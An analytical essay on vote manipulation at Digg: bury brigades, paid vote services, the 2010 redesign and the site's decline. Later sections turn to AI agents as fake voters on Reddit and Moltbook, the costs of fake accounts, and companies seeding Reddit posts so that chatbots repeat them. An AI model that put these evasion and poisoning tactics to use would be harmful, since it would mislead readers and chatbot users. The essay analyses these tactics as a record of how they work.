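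Zhu (2010) revised this conclusion in a version presented at a conference the next year under the same title. Zhu compared the scores with those from a network with random friend links. Real friends' votes were more alike, especially for users with few friends, who could perhaps keep track of them more easily. Zhu now concluded that friends did influence users' votes, but the comparison cannot separate influence from shared taste, since people choose friends who like the same things.

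We can't learn much about promotion from either version, because most users had little to do with it. About 128,000 people in Zhu's network dugg something that month. If even 1.9 percent of them, more than 2,400 people, voted very much as their friends did, they could have mattered a great deal, because a few dozen votes could promote a story. Friends could therefore decide much of what reached the front page even if they had little influence on the typical user.

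Habit and returned favours are more likely than collusion to explain most of these votes. None of the studies includes messages in which top users agreed to digg one another's stories, and the site's design made such an agreement largely unnecessary. Some may still have colluded, which cannot be ruled out from the voting records. A ban on collusion would not have affected users who dugg whatever their friends dugg, but Digg's discount on friends' votes applied to them as well as to any colluders, which is why honest users felt punished by it.

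### What carries over

The advantage of being seen also applies on any site where early votes decide how many other people see an item. On such sites, a vote from a well-followed account brings in more votes, so counting each vote as an independent opinion overstates the support. This matters much less where the system chooses what each person judges, because voters cannot seek out a friend's item to vote for.

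Digg's power users are a poor model for automated accounts. There were few of them, anyone could look up their names and votes, and Digg could talk to them, as it did before it removed the Top Users list. They were also hard to replace. The top 3 percent of the 1,020 users in Lerman's first study submitted many stories and also made 11 percent of the group's diggs and 8 percent of its comments. A thousand new accounts opened to push a link start without fans and contribute little else, so a site would lose almost nothing by removing them, if it could find them.

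## Organised burying and bought votes on Digg

Digg's top users may never have agreed to vote for one another, but other groups did arrange votes. The Digg Patriots planned theirs by email, and another group sold votes for a dollar each. The Patriots spent much of their effort burying other people's stories, which took fewer people than promoting their own.

### Why burying took so few people

A story needed dozens of diggs to reach the front page, but a small group could bury it while it was still in the queue and hardly anyone had seen it. The blog Death by 1000 Papercuts (2007) explained that users could then find the story only by searching for it and ticking a box to include buried stories.

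Digg never published the number of buries this took. Rose had said that it varied with a story's diggs. If stories with more diggs took more buries, burying had the most effect in the first few minutes, as the Patriots believed. One member, R.J. Carter, later explained that many early buries would keep a story off the front page, but the same number spread over time would not. In an exchange reproduced in Gawker's *Is Digg Being Hijacked by a Right-Wing Fringe Group?*, members watched for an article they expected someone to submit. They had buried it ten minutes after it appeared, when it had only five diggs.

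Slashdot's *Buried By The Brigade At Digg*, an essay from August 2010, argued that false promotion does at least as much harm as burying. Because readers have limited attention, a story that friends push onto the front page takes attention from all the others, while a buried story leaves more for the rest. According to the essay, nobody complains about false promotion because its harm is spread so thinly.

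Slashdot's readers disagreed. One imagined a group of 50 people on a site where 50 buries remove a story. On Reddit, 100 votes in favour would outweigh theirs, but on Digg even 1,000 diggs would not bring the story back. Another pointed out that a falsely promoted story soon reaches a large audience that can bury it, while a story buried in the queue never reaches the people who could rescue it. A third thought large publications were safe, because their articles carried a Digg button and their readers could vote without visiting the queue. But those diggs would not have helped if they came after the story was buried.

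The essay's reasoning works for a single buried story, since another of similar quality will probably take its place, but less well for a campaign. If a group buries everything from one newspaper, Digg's readers lose all of that newspaper's reporting and have no way of noticing.

The essay also suggested how a site might detect such a campaign. If a story really breaks the rules, a roughly constant share of its viewers should report it, whereas an organised group would cause a sudden jump in that share. But a story that disappears within ten minutes has had too few viewers to establish its normal share.

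Outsiders could not measure burying directly. Digg Spy, a live feed of activity on the site, included some buries, and a tool called the Bury Recorder collected them. According to Techipedia's *Kevin Rose and Jay Adelson Respond to Digg Complaints*, Rose said the feed captured only a fraction of what happened. Saleem (2008), a prominent Digg user, put the fraction at a tenth and said that this tenth did not cover all stories. The Patriots' emails are therefore much better evidence than the feed.

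### Inside the Digg Patriots

Two users, Lizbett and VRayZ, founded the group in May 2009 as a private Yahoo mailing list. The fullest account is Peterson's master's thesis, *User-Generated Censorship* (2013), which is based on 12,742 messages that at least 54 members exchanged over eleven months. The messages linked to almost 7,000 Digg stories that the group wanted to bury or promote, about twenty a day.

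In a typical exchange, someone posted a link and asked the others to bury it, and others replied that they had. One member also reported the same story as spam and as pornography. Digg's terms of service banned any "organized effort" to affect the rankings, and the members knew it. One warned the others to be careful whom they invited, because the bury list could get them all banned.

They also had a rule to wait 24 hours before commenting on a liberal story, because they believed that Digg's formula treated comments as a sign of interest. By then, a story had usually missed its chance of promotion. Many of them had come to Digg to fight with liberals, so waiting took some restraint, and at least one vented on the mailing list instead. But they tried to start conversations under one another's stories to draw in other users.

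For promotion, the group relied on "mutuals", users who had listed each other as friends. A member known as J., who worked out how to choose them, advised a struggling member to submit nothing for two or three weeks and dig active users' stories instead. J. also said to drop anyone who had dugg fewer than four or five of the member's recent submissions. J. avoided people living east of the Middle East because the time difference would make them vote too late. J. did not care about mutuals' politics, and happily kept a feminist environmentalist who was good at digging J.'s stories. Another member took over a month to reach 125 diggs per submission this way.

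These mutuals helped to promote conservative stories without knowing the group existed. In return, the Patriots dugg many stories they disliked, which one member described as months of digging "TRASH". Lizbett alone dugg 76,000 stories between April 2009 and August 2010, or about 150 a day. A Patriot's public voting record must have looked much like any other power user's, and buries were anonymous, so someone searching the diggs for a group that voted on party lines could easily have missed them.

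How much the group achieved is less clear. About 20 percent of Lizbett's roughly 1,600 submissions reached the front page, compared with 27 percent of Sorcini's. Members shared a screenshot to celebrate burying four of the last five stories from one liberal user. But in December 2009 one member complained that another liberal kept reaching the front page, and stories that members thought they had buried sometimes appeared there later. Their own stories could also stall. Lizbett wrote that one with over 300 diggs reached the front page only after she complained to Digg, and some members began to suspect that staff were choosing the stories by hand.

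In March 2010 VRayZ guessed that another 10 or 15 active members would be enough to turn Digg conservative, so the group evidently did not think it had succeeded yet. Peterson calls the group's exact impact uncertain, because he could find no data on Digg's rankings from the period and it was unclear what to compare them with.

### The AlterNet allegations

On August 5, 2010, the liberal news site AlterNet published an exposé of the group by a blogger writing as OleOleOlson. Its claims were stronger than the surviving emails can support. According to MediaPost's *Are Digg Patriots a Harbinger of What's to Come*, the exposé described a group of about 100 who could bury over 90 percent of the articles from certain users and websites within one to three hours.

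Peterson could identify only about half that many members, though Olson may have seen more of the evidence. Olson estimated that the group had exchanged 30,000 to 40,000 messages. He said most were missing from the published archive because his team's software had removed them while redacting personal details.

The 90 percent figure is harder to assess. Very few stories reached the front page anyway, so a high failure rate would prove little. Burial is more specific than failing to reach the front page, and a search could confirm it, but nobody outside Digg could see who had buried a story. A proper test would compare the targets with similar users whom the Patriots did not target, or with the same users before May 2009. The emails include no such comparison.

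Another allegation, that members each used several accounts, has better evidence. Gawker reported that they had circulated advice on opening duplicate accounts and replacing banned ones, and Lizbett herself had moved to a second account. The group was therefore a voting ring that also used Sybil accounts, and its 54 known members could have cast more than 54 buries against a story.

Olson was a progressive activist and the user the Patriots hated most. He published guides that taught progressives to use mutuals much as the Patriots did, and the few members Peterson reached were angry that Olson had escaped blame for this. Gawker also noted that the conservative site Hot Air had made similarly convincing accusations against left-wing groups.

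Olson's politics are a good reason to distrust his choice of excerpts and his estimate of the damage, but less reason to doubt the group's existence or purpose, since Carter confirmed both to Peterson and said he was proud of what it had done. Digg's spokesperson called the exposé "an interesting look" at how far people would go, and the company was about to remove the bury button anyway.

### Diggs for sale

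Other people organised votes for money. By October 2006 a service called User/Submitter was charging publishers for diggs and offering Digg's users 10 cents for each one they cast. Digg seemed able to cope at first. Adelson said the formula had many features to prevent fraud, and a reporter's test account stopped working within hours of digging the service's stories, according to TechTaxi's *Site claims to pay users for submitting stories* (2006).

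The journalist Annalee Newitz then tried the service for a Wired News article, "I Bought Votes on Digg". Newitz made a blog of crowd photographs for the experiment and submitted it to Digg. After four and a half hours it had only the submitter's own digg, according to Writers Write's *Wired Reporter Buys Votes on Digg* (2007). Newitz then paid User/Submitter for votes, and the blog reached the front page.

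One trial is not enough to show how often the method worked. The bought votes may also not have been enough by themselves, since early diggs tended to attract genuine ones. But the same blog had attracted no votes before Newitz paid for them, so its photographs are unlikely to explain the votes it got afterwards. In *Wired's Digg slam is offside*, Ingram objected that it looked bad for Wired to stage an event that embarrassed Digg, because Wired's parent company also owned Digg's rival Reddit. This is a fair complaint about Wired's motives, but it does not affect the result of the trial.

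A competitor, Subvert and Profit, appeared in spring 2007. It charged a dollar per digg, paid its voters 50 to 75 cents of that, and said that about $75 would put a story on the front page and bring it 25,000 clicks. These figures come from its own advertising, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Pay For Diggs*. If a front-page story brought only the 10,000 to 15,000 visitors that Cohn reported, each visitor would still have cost less than a cent. The company said a click on a conventional online advertisement cost about 15 cents.

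Subvert and Profit also explained how it avoided detection:

- It chose voters for each story who had little in common in their past diggs.
- It hid the paid story in a short list of random ones, and voters had to digg them all. Digg's staff could therefore join the service without learning which story a client had paid for.

If the service worked as advertised, the paid strangers chosen in this way would have avoided the discount that Digg's formula applied to votes from friends and loyal fans.

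According to ClickZ's *Subverting Digg for Fun and Profit*, the company later advertised that it had a million voters on Digg. That is hard to believe, since Digg had claimed only about 900,000 registered users in February 2007. But rings were still selling access to the front page in 2010, and Larson recalls in *Digg's v4 launch* that they threatened the lives of Digg's staff over changes meant to stop them. Larson doesn't say how many stories the rings promoted, though the threats suggest that the changes were costing them money.

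### Votes seconds apart

If many people were voting for money or favours, some probably did not read what they voted for. Zhu looked for signs of this in 154 million diggs cast between December 2004 and March 2009. About 35 percent came within a minute of the same user's previous digg, and more than 12.75 percent, or nearly 20 million, came within five seconds.

Zhu took the five-second cutoff from a study of Facebook that used it to identify automatically generated messages, but did not insist that it was right for Digg. To show why heavy voting is suspicious, Zhu imagined a user who diggs 200 stories a day and spends two and a half minutes finding and reading each one. This would take more than eight hours a day. At the same pace, Lizbett's 150 stories a day would have taken more than six.

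Short gaps can also have innocent explanations. Someone might open ten articles in separate tabs, read them all and then digg the best ones together. Others voted on headlines alone, as Sorcini admitted he often did. Users could also digg quickly from the friends page until Digg changed it in September 2007, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu found a similar pattern in March and April 2009. A paid voter working through one of Subvert and Profit's lists, a Patriot repaying favours or a script could have produced the same timing. The timing is good evidence that people often voted without reading just beforehand, but it does not show why.

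The figures also include diggs cast after a story had reached the front page, when they could no longer affect its promotion. They are counts of votes rather than people, so a few very active users may account for most of the rapid votes.

Zhu found more direct hints of Sybil attacks. Many accounts registered at about the same time had names that differed only in their final digits. Some stories received a large share of their diggs from accounts registered on the day of submission. Zhu declined to treat either finding as evidence of an attack. The second could have been caused by a website that asked its readers to join Digg and vote for its article. The stories were still in the queue, so if these were attacks, they had not yet worked. The designers of SumUp, a system for limiting the influence of fake accounts, investigated such attacks on Digg more directly.

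### The cost of organising people

A bury brigade has much less power on a site like Reddit, where upvotes can outweigh downvotes, but sites that automatically remove a post after enough complaints still have something like Digg's bury button. Peterson recounts that in 2010 a blogger asked followers to report a Facebook post by the politician Sarah Palin as hate speech. Facebook's automated system removed the post within a day, although it broke none of the site's rules.

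The groups on Digg also had to find people, keep them voting and tell them what to vote for. Subvert and Profit spent at least half its revenue on voters, and it had to recruit so openly that Digg's staff could have signed up. The Patriots wanted to grow but were so afraid of infiltrators that they admitted only two new members in eleven months. J. thought it could take two or three months just to become known to Digg's active users.

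The Patriots' need to write to one another also exposed them. Accounts differ on how the emails from their mailing list got out. Olson said an unhappy member had leaked them, Gawker reported that Olson had joined the group undercover, and Carter accused one of Olson's colleagues of hacking into Carter's account. The group then moved to Skype, and some of those chats leaked too.

In 2012, a libertarian Reddit user automated some of this work with a program called LibertyBot. Supporters of the presidential candidate Ron Paul could lend it their accounts, and it voted down anything his critics posted, dozens of times within minutes. Nobody had to send round a bury list, but the program still needed people willing to lend their accounts. Someone with enough AI agents would not need those people, so there would be no unhappy member to leak the plan. Investigators would have to work from the votes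 and account records, which on Digg were seldom enough to show whether anyone had cheated.

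## What brought Digg down

Groups had been gaming Digg's votes for at least four years when the site lost about a third of its visitors in late 2010. The columnist Mike Elgan linked the two in a column quoted in The Week's *Is Digg doomed?*, arguing that Digg had let "Digg Super Users" game the system, stopped being democratic and so alienated bloggers and geeks.

The timing counts against the idea that power users brought Digg down. In 2006 a small group already supplied much of the front page, and other users were calling them a cabal. Yet Digg's audience kept growing. Digg claimed 20 million monthly visitors in early 2007, and the Washington Examiner's *Digg built a new way for Internet sharing* gives a figure of between 36 and 38 million for 2009. Distrust may have built up slowly, and Digg may have been losing good contributors while it gained casual readers. But a cause that first appeared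 around 2010 would explain the fall better.

### When the visitors left

Digg released its redesign, version 4, on August 25, 2010. Outsiders had to rely on measurement companies' estimates of its traffic. Gulf News' *Digg loses out on traffic after site modifications* and the International Business Times (2011) cited estimates from Compete, and The Next Web's *Digg's traffic is collapsing at home and abroad* (2010) cited estimates from Hitwise. The blogger happygeek gave figures in *Kevin Rose promises fix for buggy new Digg* without naming a source.

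| Figures from | Period | Change in visitors or visits |
|---|---|---|
| happygeek | Year before version 4 | 30 million to 25 million a month (−17%) |
| Compete, in Gulf News | March to April 2010 | 38 million to 24.7 million a month (−35%) |
| Compete, in International Business Times | November 2009 to July 2010 | 7.9 million to 8.1 million a month (+2%) |
| Compete, in International Business Times | July to November 2010 | 8.1 million to 5.3 million a month (−35%) |
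| Hitwise, in The Next Web | End of August to late September 2010 | −26% in the US, −34% in the UK |
| The Week | Before version 4 to March 2011 | 18 million to 12 million a month (−33%) |

The estimates roughly agree about the months after the August 2010 redesign but not about the year before it, so they are consistent enough to trust only for the rough size of the later losses. Compete's two sets of figures cannot be measuring the same thing. In vaf's 2011 discussion thread, *Reddit Traffic has Exploded in 12 Months*, a former Reddit administrator who had seen that site's server logs called companies like Compete "terrible at estimating traffic".

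The sudden drop in April 2010 may partly reflect how visitors were counted. A year earlier, Digg had introduced the DiggBar, a toolbar that displayed other websites inside a Digg page, so anyone who followed a shortened Digg link from elsewhere counted as a visitor to Digg. Gulf News repeated a suggestion that removing the bar had caused the drop. If so, many of the lost visitors had never read the front page. This explanation fits the April figure, which was close to the 26 million Digg had claimed in 2008, before the bar existed. But the Los Angeles Times' *On his first morning as Digg CEO, Kevin Rose shakes things up* (2010) reported only a plan to remove the bar, so it may still have been in place that month.

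TechRadar's records of its own visitors are better evidence that Digg was declining before version 4. *The death of Digg is not exaggerated* reported that the technology site's traffic from Digg had fallen by 97 percent in a year and by 86 percent since the version 4 redesign. These figures imply that for every 100 visitors Digg had sent a year earlier, it was sending about 21 just before the redesign and three when the article appeared, so most of the loss came before the redesign. TechRadar is only one publisher, and its traffic depended on how often its stories were promoted, but Google's estimates, as reported by Pingdom, also put Digg's peak before the redesign, in mid-2009.

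### Was it Google?

Panda, a change to Google's search ranking, cannot have led to Digg's version 4, because Google first released it in February 2011, six months after the redesign. In *Digg's v4 launch*, Larson recalls that Panda halved Digg's traffic, ended its first and only profitable month, and set the company on the path to version 4.

Larson joined Digg in April 2010, the day after Adelson left, so he was not there for a loss that he places "several years earlier". He is imprecise about other dates too. He remembers selling the company about a year after the launch, but the sale came almost two years after it. He may have given a real event the wrong name, since TechRadar's *Whatever happened to Digg?* mentions changes to Google's ranking in 2010 that made Digg links less valuable. Rose said in 2012 that the company had made its decisions about version 4 because traffic was declining,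 and Gizmodo Australia, which reported this, dated the decline to May 2010.

A loss of traffic that spring came too late to have prompted the redesign. Adelson presented version 4 in March 2010, and Digg's head of product, Keval Desai, said it had taken more than a year to build. Falling traffic could explain why the company released it before it was ready, and this part of Larson's account is first-hand. Panda itself may have hurt Digg in 2011, but many users had already left by then.

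### What version 4 changed

Adelson's reasons for the redesign had little to do with manipulation. "One size fits all just doesn't work anymore," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Digg overhaul expected to lessen coveted traffic spikes to publishers* (2010). News could take hours or days to reach the front page, and the stories there reflected the tastes of a mostly geeky core of users. Publishers also wanted steady traffic instead of occasional spikes. In The Next Web's *The Future Of Digg* (2010), Desai added that the old software made new features hard to build and that traffic had stopped growing.

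Version 4 replaced the shared front page with a personal one called My News, which showed users the stories that the people and publishers they followed had submitted or dugg. Publishers could have their articles submitted automatically. The Next Web (2010) explained before the launch that digging a story would have the same effect as submitting it, because it would put the story in front of the digger's followers. Stories with enough support reached Top News, a shared list on a second tab.

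The public queue disappeared. In Rhaomi's *User-driven discontent* (2010), a post on the community site MetaFilter, a Digg user of more than three years said that people who followed nobody could vote only on stories that had already reached Top News. In practice, the user said, only large publishers and power users with hundreds of contacts could expect to get a story there.

Digg's version 4 redesign strengthened the advantage that well-connected users already had. Previously, if someone without followers submitted an excellent article, strangers could find it in the queue for a short time. After the redesign, nobody would see it unless they happened to visit that user's profile.

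Rose defended removing the queue by saying it had received only 0.4 percent of more than 200 million page views in July, according to The Next Web's *Kevin Rose Responds To Digg Users, First Wave Of Changes Incoming* (2010). That is still about 26,000 page views a day. Some of those visitors were the strangers who gave unknown submitters a chance, so the queue influenced what everyone else read far more than its share of page views suggests. Rose promised to soon add a view of popular upcoming stories.

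The removal of the bury button is the clearest case of a change meant to stop manipulation. "By removing the bury button we have put a stop to the bury brigades," Rose wrote. Desai said that brigades had used the button to kill off entire genres of content. Users could now hide a story from themselves or report it, and if enough people hid it, a moderator checked whether it broke the rules. A group like the Digg Patriots could no longer remove a story without a moderator's agreement. Rhaomi reported that many of the Patriots were complaining that the site was no longer worth using, and many of their opponents had the same complaint.

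Some people expected the redesign to weaken power users as well. Peacock, in *New Digg Beta Allows Publishers to Submit Content Automatically*, thought competition from publishers might do this. But Desai said Digg wanted its power users to stay, so any loss of influence was probably a side effect.

### The launch and the revolt

Digg had so few spare servers that it wiped the old site's machines to make room for the new one, and it had no plan for going back to the old site. My News failed for anyone who logged in, Larson recalls, so the engineers made Top News the default and spent two days rebuilding the feature. For about a month afterwards, the site broke every four hours because the software kept adding to a list of users that it should have started afresh for each request. Eventually a single request would fetch tens of thousands of users and overwhelm the servers. Restarting everything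 cleared the list, but it then began growing again.

On August 30 protesters used the automatic submissions to fill Top News with stories from Reddit. This sent Reddit 250,000 hits and 9,000 new users in a day, according to The Next Web's *Digg Sends Reddit 250,000 Hits And 9,000 New Users In A Day* (2010). Silicon Republic reported that, according to the analytics company StatCounter, Digg's share of the two sites' combined traffic fell to 7.6 percent that day. But StatCounter was measuring visits to the websites in its own network. Digg would have sent those websites few visitors while Top News was full of links to Reddit, even if none of Digg's users had left.

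Desai said on September 2 that traffic was about the same as before the launch, and that two separate bugs had let Reddit and the blog Mashable dominate Top News and had kept users' own submissions from being considered for promotion. The traffic claim may have been true for the first week, when curiosity and the protest brought people in. Hitwise recorded the fall in September. The site also broke down regularly that month, so Hitwise's figures can't be used to distinguish people who disliked the new design from people who couldn't get it to work.

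Matt Williams, Rose's successor as chief executive, apologised in October and promised to bring back the bury button, The Mary Sue reported. The upcoming section had already returned. In 2011 Williams said that traffic had risen by 20 percent from its low point. If Digg had lost a third of its traffic, that rise would have recovered less than half of the loss. But according to Spong's project, traffic kept falling well into 2011. Most of the lost audience did not come back after Digg restored the old features, though by then many people had moved to other sites.

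### Competition, money and the sale

Digg also had new competitors for its basic service of showing people what others were reading. Facebook released its Like button in April 2010, and 350,000 websites had added it by September, according to TechRadar's retrospective. MediaPost reported that Gawker Media was now getting more visitors from Facebook, Twitter and StumbleUpon than from Digg, and that its total from social sites had doubled in a year to 20 million visits a month. Readers still followed shared links, but fewer needed Digg to find them. Lerman told the Washington Examiner that other specialised sites were suffering from the same "Facebook effect".

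Digg did not have the money for a long recovery. It had raised about $40 million from investors and was losing money when it launched version 4. In October 2010 it cut its staff from 67 to 42, while Reddit, with a comparable audience, had about ten employees and the backing of a large publisher, Condé Nast, according to Ingram. In the second part of TechRadar's *Whatever happened to Digg?*, Drew Curtis, who founded the link-sharing site Fark, blamed Digg's investors. He argued that Digg could have been profitable for years at a modest size, but investors wanted a much larger success and pushed it to gamble on overtaking Twitter. Curtis owned all of Fark, so he was also defending his own way of running a business. Still, his account fits Larson's memory of the launch as a last big attempt.

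Digg sold its parts in three deals in 2012 for a total of about $16 million, less than a tenth of what Google had reportedly discussed paying in 2008. The Washington Post took on fifteen of Digg's employees in a deal worth a reported $12 million, and LinkedIn bought patents. Betaworks paid $500,000, which is often quoted as the price of the whole company.

### How much manipulation explains

Distrust of power users played some part in the revolt. One of the sixteen complaints that Rose answered was that version 4 had given power users and mainstream publishers more control over the front page. But this was an objection to the redesign, and some power users joined the revolt. Hitwise's research director said in TechRadar's *UK Digg traffic 'down 34%' after redesign* that many prominent power users had publicly moved to Reddit. Creative Bloq argued that power users had submitted most of Digg's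 content and that the site never filled the gap they left, which would mean that their departure hurt Digg more than their presence had.

Manipulation may have done more harm indirectly, because Digg removed the bury button to stop it. Search Engine Land's *Digg v4* called the removal "the most flagrant offense" of the redesign. But it was one of sixteen complaints, which also included the loss of the public queue, a flood of publishers' stories and a site that kept breaking. Digg would almost certainly have faced a revolt even if it had kept the button.

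The evidence is too limited to say what percentage of Digg's decline manipulation caused, but it suggests a rough upper limit. About a third of Digg's visitors left in the months after version 4, and the removal of burying can explain only part of that loss, probably a small part. Only the opinions of people like Elgan connect the earlier decline to manipulation. The redesign, the new competitors and the shortage of money explain the collapse well enough without manipulation.

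The decline probably made manipulation easier. By October, stories were reaching the front page with fewer than 100 diggs, while the top stories had regularly received 3,000 before the redesign. A ring the size of the Digg Patriots, which had at least 54 members, could have supplied most of the votes for some of these stories.

### The comparison with Reddit

Reddit also had dominant users. The Los Angeles Times reported that in early 2009 a user called qgyh2 had submitted ten of the top eighteen links in its "environment" section. He had created the section and could moderate what others posted there, a power that no Digg user had. Reddit also had organised voting, as with LibertyBot in 2012. Its monthly page views nevertheless grew from 250 million in January 2010 to 829 million that December.

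Some of this growth came at Digg's expense, but it is hard to say how much. The former Reddit administrator thought that the steep rise had begun in early 2010 and that traffic had been doubling every year since 2005. Hitwise found that Reddit's UK traffic rose only 2.6 percent in the month when Digg's fell by a third. But Ohanian put Reddit's page views in July at almost 300 million, so most of the year's increase came after that. The revolt at Digg probably sped up growth that was already under way.

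The comparison with Reddit shows that a voting site can survive dominant users and some organised voting, but it doesn't rule out that these harmed Digg, because the sites differed in other ways. Reddit avoided a disastrous redesign, cost much less to run and let upvotes offset downvotes. One user's control of a small section is also weak evidence about Reddit's main page.

Reddit's sections may have helped it. In the 2011 thread, several users complained about spammers and manipulators on Reddit's default front page. Some had left, but others had unsubscribed from the largest sections and kept the smaller ones, which one described as "mostly free of overt spamming and manipulation". Digg's users could choose among topics but had no communities of their own to move to.

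### What carries over

Digg's response to manipulation is a warning for sites whose vote-based rankings AI agents could manipulate. Digg took a vote away from millions of users to stop a few groups from abusing it, and honest users noticed the loss more than the abuse.

Digg's users also saw the site getting worse and could leave for a free alternative, so a manipulated front page could mislead them only while they kept reading it. Someone who dislikes an AI model's answers can switch to a competitor almost as easily if they notice a problem. But poisoned feedback might change a model's answers on only one subject, and a user who doesn't know the right answer has no reason to switch. Leaving is also harder for people who didn't choose the model, such as employees whose company picked it for its leaderboard rank.

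Even a user who notices the manipulation may find it on other sites. Digg's rings had spent months or years building friends and accounts on one site, and would have had to start again on another. But someone with many AI agents could open accounts on every rival site at once.

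## What changes when the voters are AI agents

Digg has already had trouble with automated accounts. Rose and Ohanian's rebuilt version went to selected testers in April 2025, according to Popular Science's *Digg is back to take on Reddit*, and opened to everyone in January 2026. It closed two months later, and the company listed bots first among its reasons.

### Digg's second closure

In Digg's closing statement, Mezzell wrote that the company had expected bots but had not appreciated their scale, sophistication or speed. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts, but that was not enough.

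The bans show that automated accounts flooded the site, but not that they controlled what other people read. The statement gave no figures that would show how far the bots distorted the rankings, such as how many votes the banned accounts cast, how many stories they lifted or how many real people were using the site. Mezzell blamed "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts" together, so many of the accounts may have been simple scripts. Spammers who only wanted to place a link also had no need for votes.

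Digg might have failed even without bots, because users were also loyal to rival sites. Mezzell wrote that getting people to bring their friends was even harder than getting them to move. Bots and a shortage of users probably made each other worse. Five hundred fake votes a day are 1 percent of the total on a site that receives 50,000, but half on a site that receives 1,000.

The version of Digg launched in May 2026 ranks news by activity on X instead of votes on Digg. AI Directory compares it to a scoreboard, with items such as the most viewed story and the fastest climber at the top and a ranked list of the day's stories below. According to Gizmodo's *Remember Digg?*, the profile pictures of X users who posted about a story appear beside it. Engadget noted that Rose did not explain how Digg keeps bots out this time. Digg follows 1,000 chosen people on X, which should help because nobody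 can join them just by opening an account, but it also makes power users an official part of the design. If the ranking also counts views or reposts by other X users, a manipulator can buy them.

### What a vote costs

A human voting ring like Subvert and Profit or the Digg Patriots spends most of its money or effort on people, whereas someone with AI agents needs accounts instead.

Many platforms check new users by sending a code to their phone. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of their prices. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of 26 cents in the US, 10 cents in the UK and 8 cents in Russia. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification.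 Worldwide, the average was 10 cents for X or Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

Not all of these verifications work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US accounts on Facebook, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and over 90 percent with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, since many platforms block virtual numbers but cannot easily tell a physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. If the seller charged for failed attempts, 1,000 working accounts at the average US price would cost about $290 at the higher success rate and $1,240 at the lower one.

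Subvert and Profit charged $1 per digg in 2007, so 1,000 diggs would have cost $1,000 for each story. Someone who owns the accounts can reuse them on other stories until the site bans them, which may explain why votes have become so cheap. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) quotes a price of 2 cents for a Reddit upvote, a fiftieth of Subvert and Profit's price. At 2 cents a vote, a 26-cent account would pay for itself after thirteen votes. But this is an advertised price, and Reddit may remove the votes after the buyer has paid.

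Making the accounts behave plausibly used to cost much more than opening them. A 2022 study by one of the Cambridge researchers found that ten euros bought about 90,000 fake views or only 200 fake comments on a typical post. A language model can now write comments that fit the discussion and do the daily digging that took up so much of the Patriots' time.

An agent group has some expenses that a group of volunteers doesn't. Its owner has to pay to run the models, find internet addresses that the site hasn't blocked, and replace banned accounts. The Cambridge prices cover only the phone check. An account with a believable history also takes time to build, though an agent can build many at once.

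The saving is therefore largest for a group that needs many accounts over a long time. Ten friends can still promote one article for free.

### Automated votes on Reddit and Moltbook

Low prices make automated voting possible, and some of the largest published figures on how much of it happens come from Reddit. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in June 2026 that the company revoked nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land (2026). In April, Reddit had said it was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day. For comparison, the 154 million diggs that Zhu examined averaged about 100,000 a day over Digg's first four years.

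The figure does not separate AI agents from simple scripts or paid people. Huffman also did not give the total number of votes or estimate how many fake ones Reddit misses, so nobody can work out what share of votes on Reddit are fake. Reddit also has a commercial reason to publicise its enforcement, because it sells advertisers access to conversations between real people.

It is even harder to show that the problem has grown. Reddit caught 25,000 "spammy" posts and comments a day in early 2026, up from a year earlier. But according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), the company attributed the increase mainly to better detection.

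Some manipulators now want to reach chatbots more than readers. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that companies selling peptides had spammed a Reddit forum to reach chatbots. According to Creative Collaboration's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026), the forum's moderators restricted posts on the subject. Novaknown estimates that about twenty upvotes, which cost 40 cents, will lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. A story with twenty votes usually disappeared from Digg's queue, but a Reddit post with that many may influence the answers many people get from a chatbot even if few people read the post itself.

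On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, nearly all the voters are supposed to be automated. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million Moltbook posts from 40 days in early 2026. The posts had about 3.16 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes. Downvotes were therefore about 0.6 percent of all votes, while on Reddit they are typically 10 to 20 percent. The account with the most karma, Moltbook's measure of reputation, had 235,000 points but only four posts.

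A post's upvotes had almost no correlation with its length (0.06) or with whether it contained a link (0.02). Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that the votes gave no indication of quality. That goes further than the evidence, because a long post is not necessarily a good one and they did not have people rate the posts. Upvotes correlated more with the number of comments (0.32), probably because posts with early votes were shown to more agents.

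Their explanation for the weak voting is more convincing. Moltbook's agents fetch a checklist from the site every half hour and work through it. The checklist included an instruction to look at the feed and suggestions to comment and post, but for a long time upvoting was only a recommendation elsewhere in the instructions. The agents largely ignored such recommendations until Moltbook made them steps in the checklist, and 97.3 percent of comments received no upvotes.

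This would give anyone who controlled the checklist a great deal of power over the votes. More than 15,000 agents were active each day in early February, and an instruction to upvote a certain post could have reached many of them within half an hour. The Patriots had to email their members and rely on enough of them being awake. Zerhoudi and colleagues report no such case among the agents, but they did find that other changes to the instructions quickly altered what the agents did.

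Moltbook may not be as automated as it looks. *The Moltbook Illusion* traced manipulation there to human operators, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) cautions that nobody can fully verify how independently the agents act. But some accounts were certainly automated. The most active account still running at the end of the study had posted or commented 58,995 times, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. To avoid notice, an owner would have to slow the agent down considerably.

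### Voting alike without agreeing

Agents can distort a ranking even when nobody intends to manipulate it. If 1,000 people each ask an AI assistant to read Digg for them and digg the good stories, and the assistants all run on the same model, they will tend to choose the same stories even if they never communicate. This would be neither a Sybil attack, since every account belongs to a different person, nor collusion.

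Suppose 1,000 assistants run on the same model, which favors half of the stories. Each assistant diggs a favored story with a probability of 77 percent and any other story with a probability of 23 percent. Even though the assistants decide separately, a favored story gets about 770 diggs and any other story about 230. One model's moderate preference, counted 1,000 times, therefore looks like a strong preference among 1,000 people.

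The loss of information depends on *ρ*, the average correlation between two agents' votes across many stories. *ρ* is 0 if one agent's vote gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always vote the same way. In this example *ρ* is about 0.3, which is moderate. Any two assistants agree on about 65 percent of stories, compared with 50 percent if each voted by coin toss.

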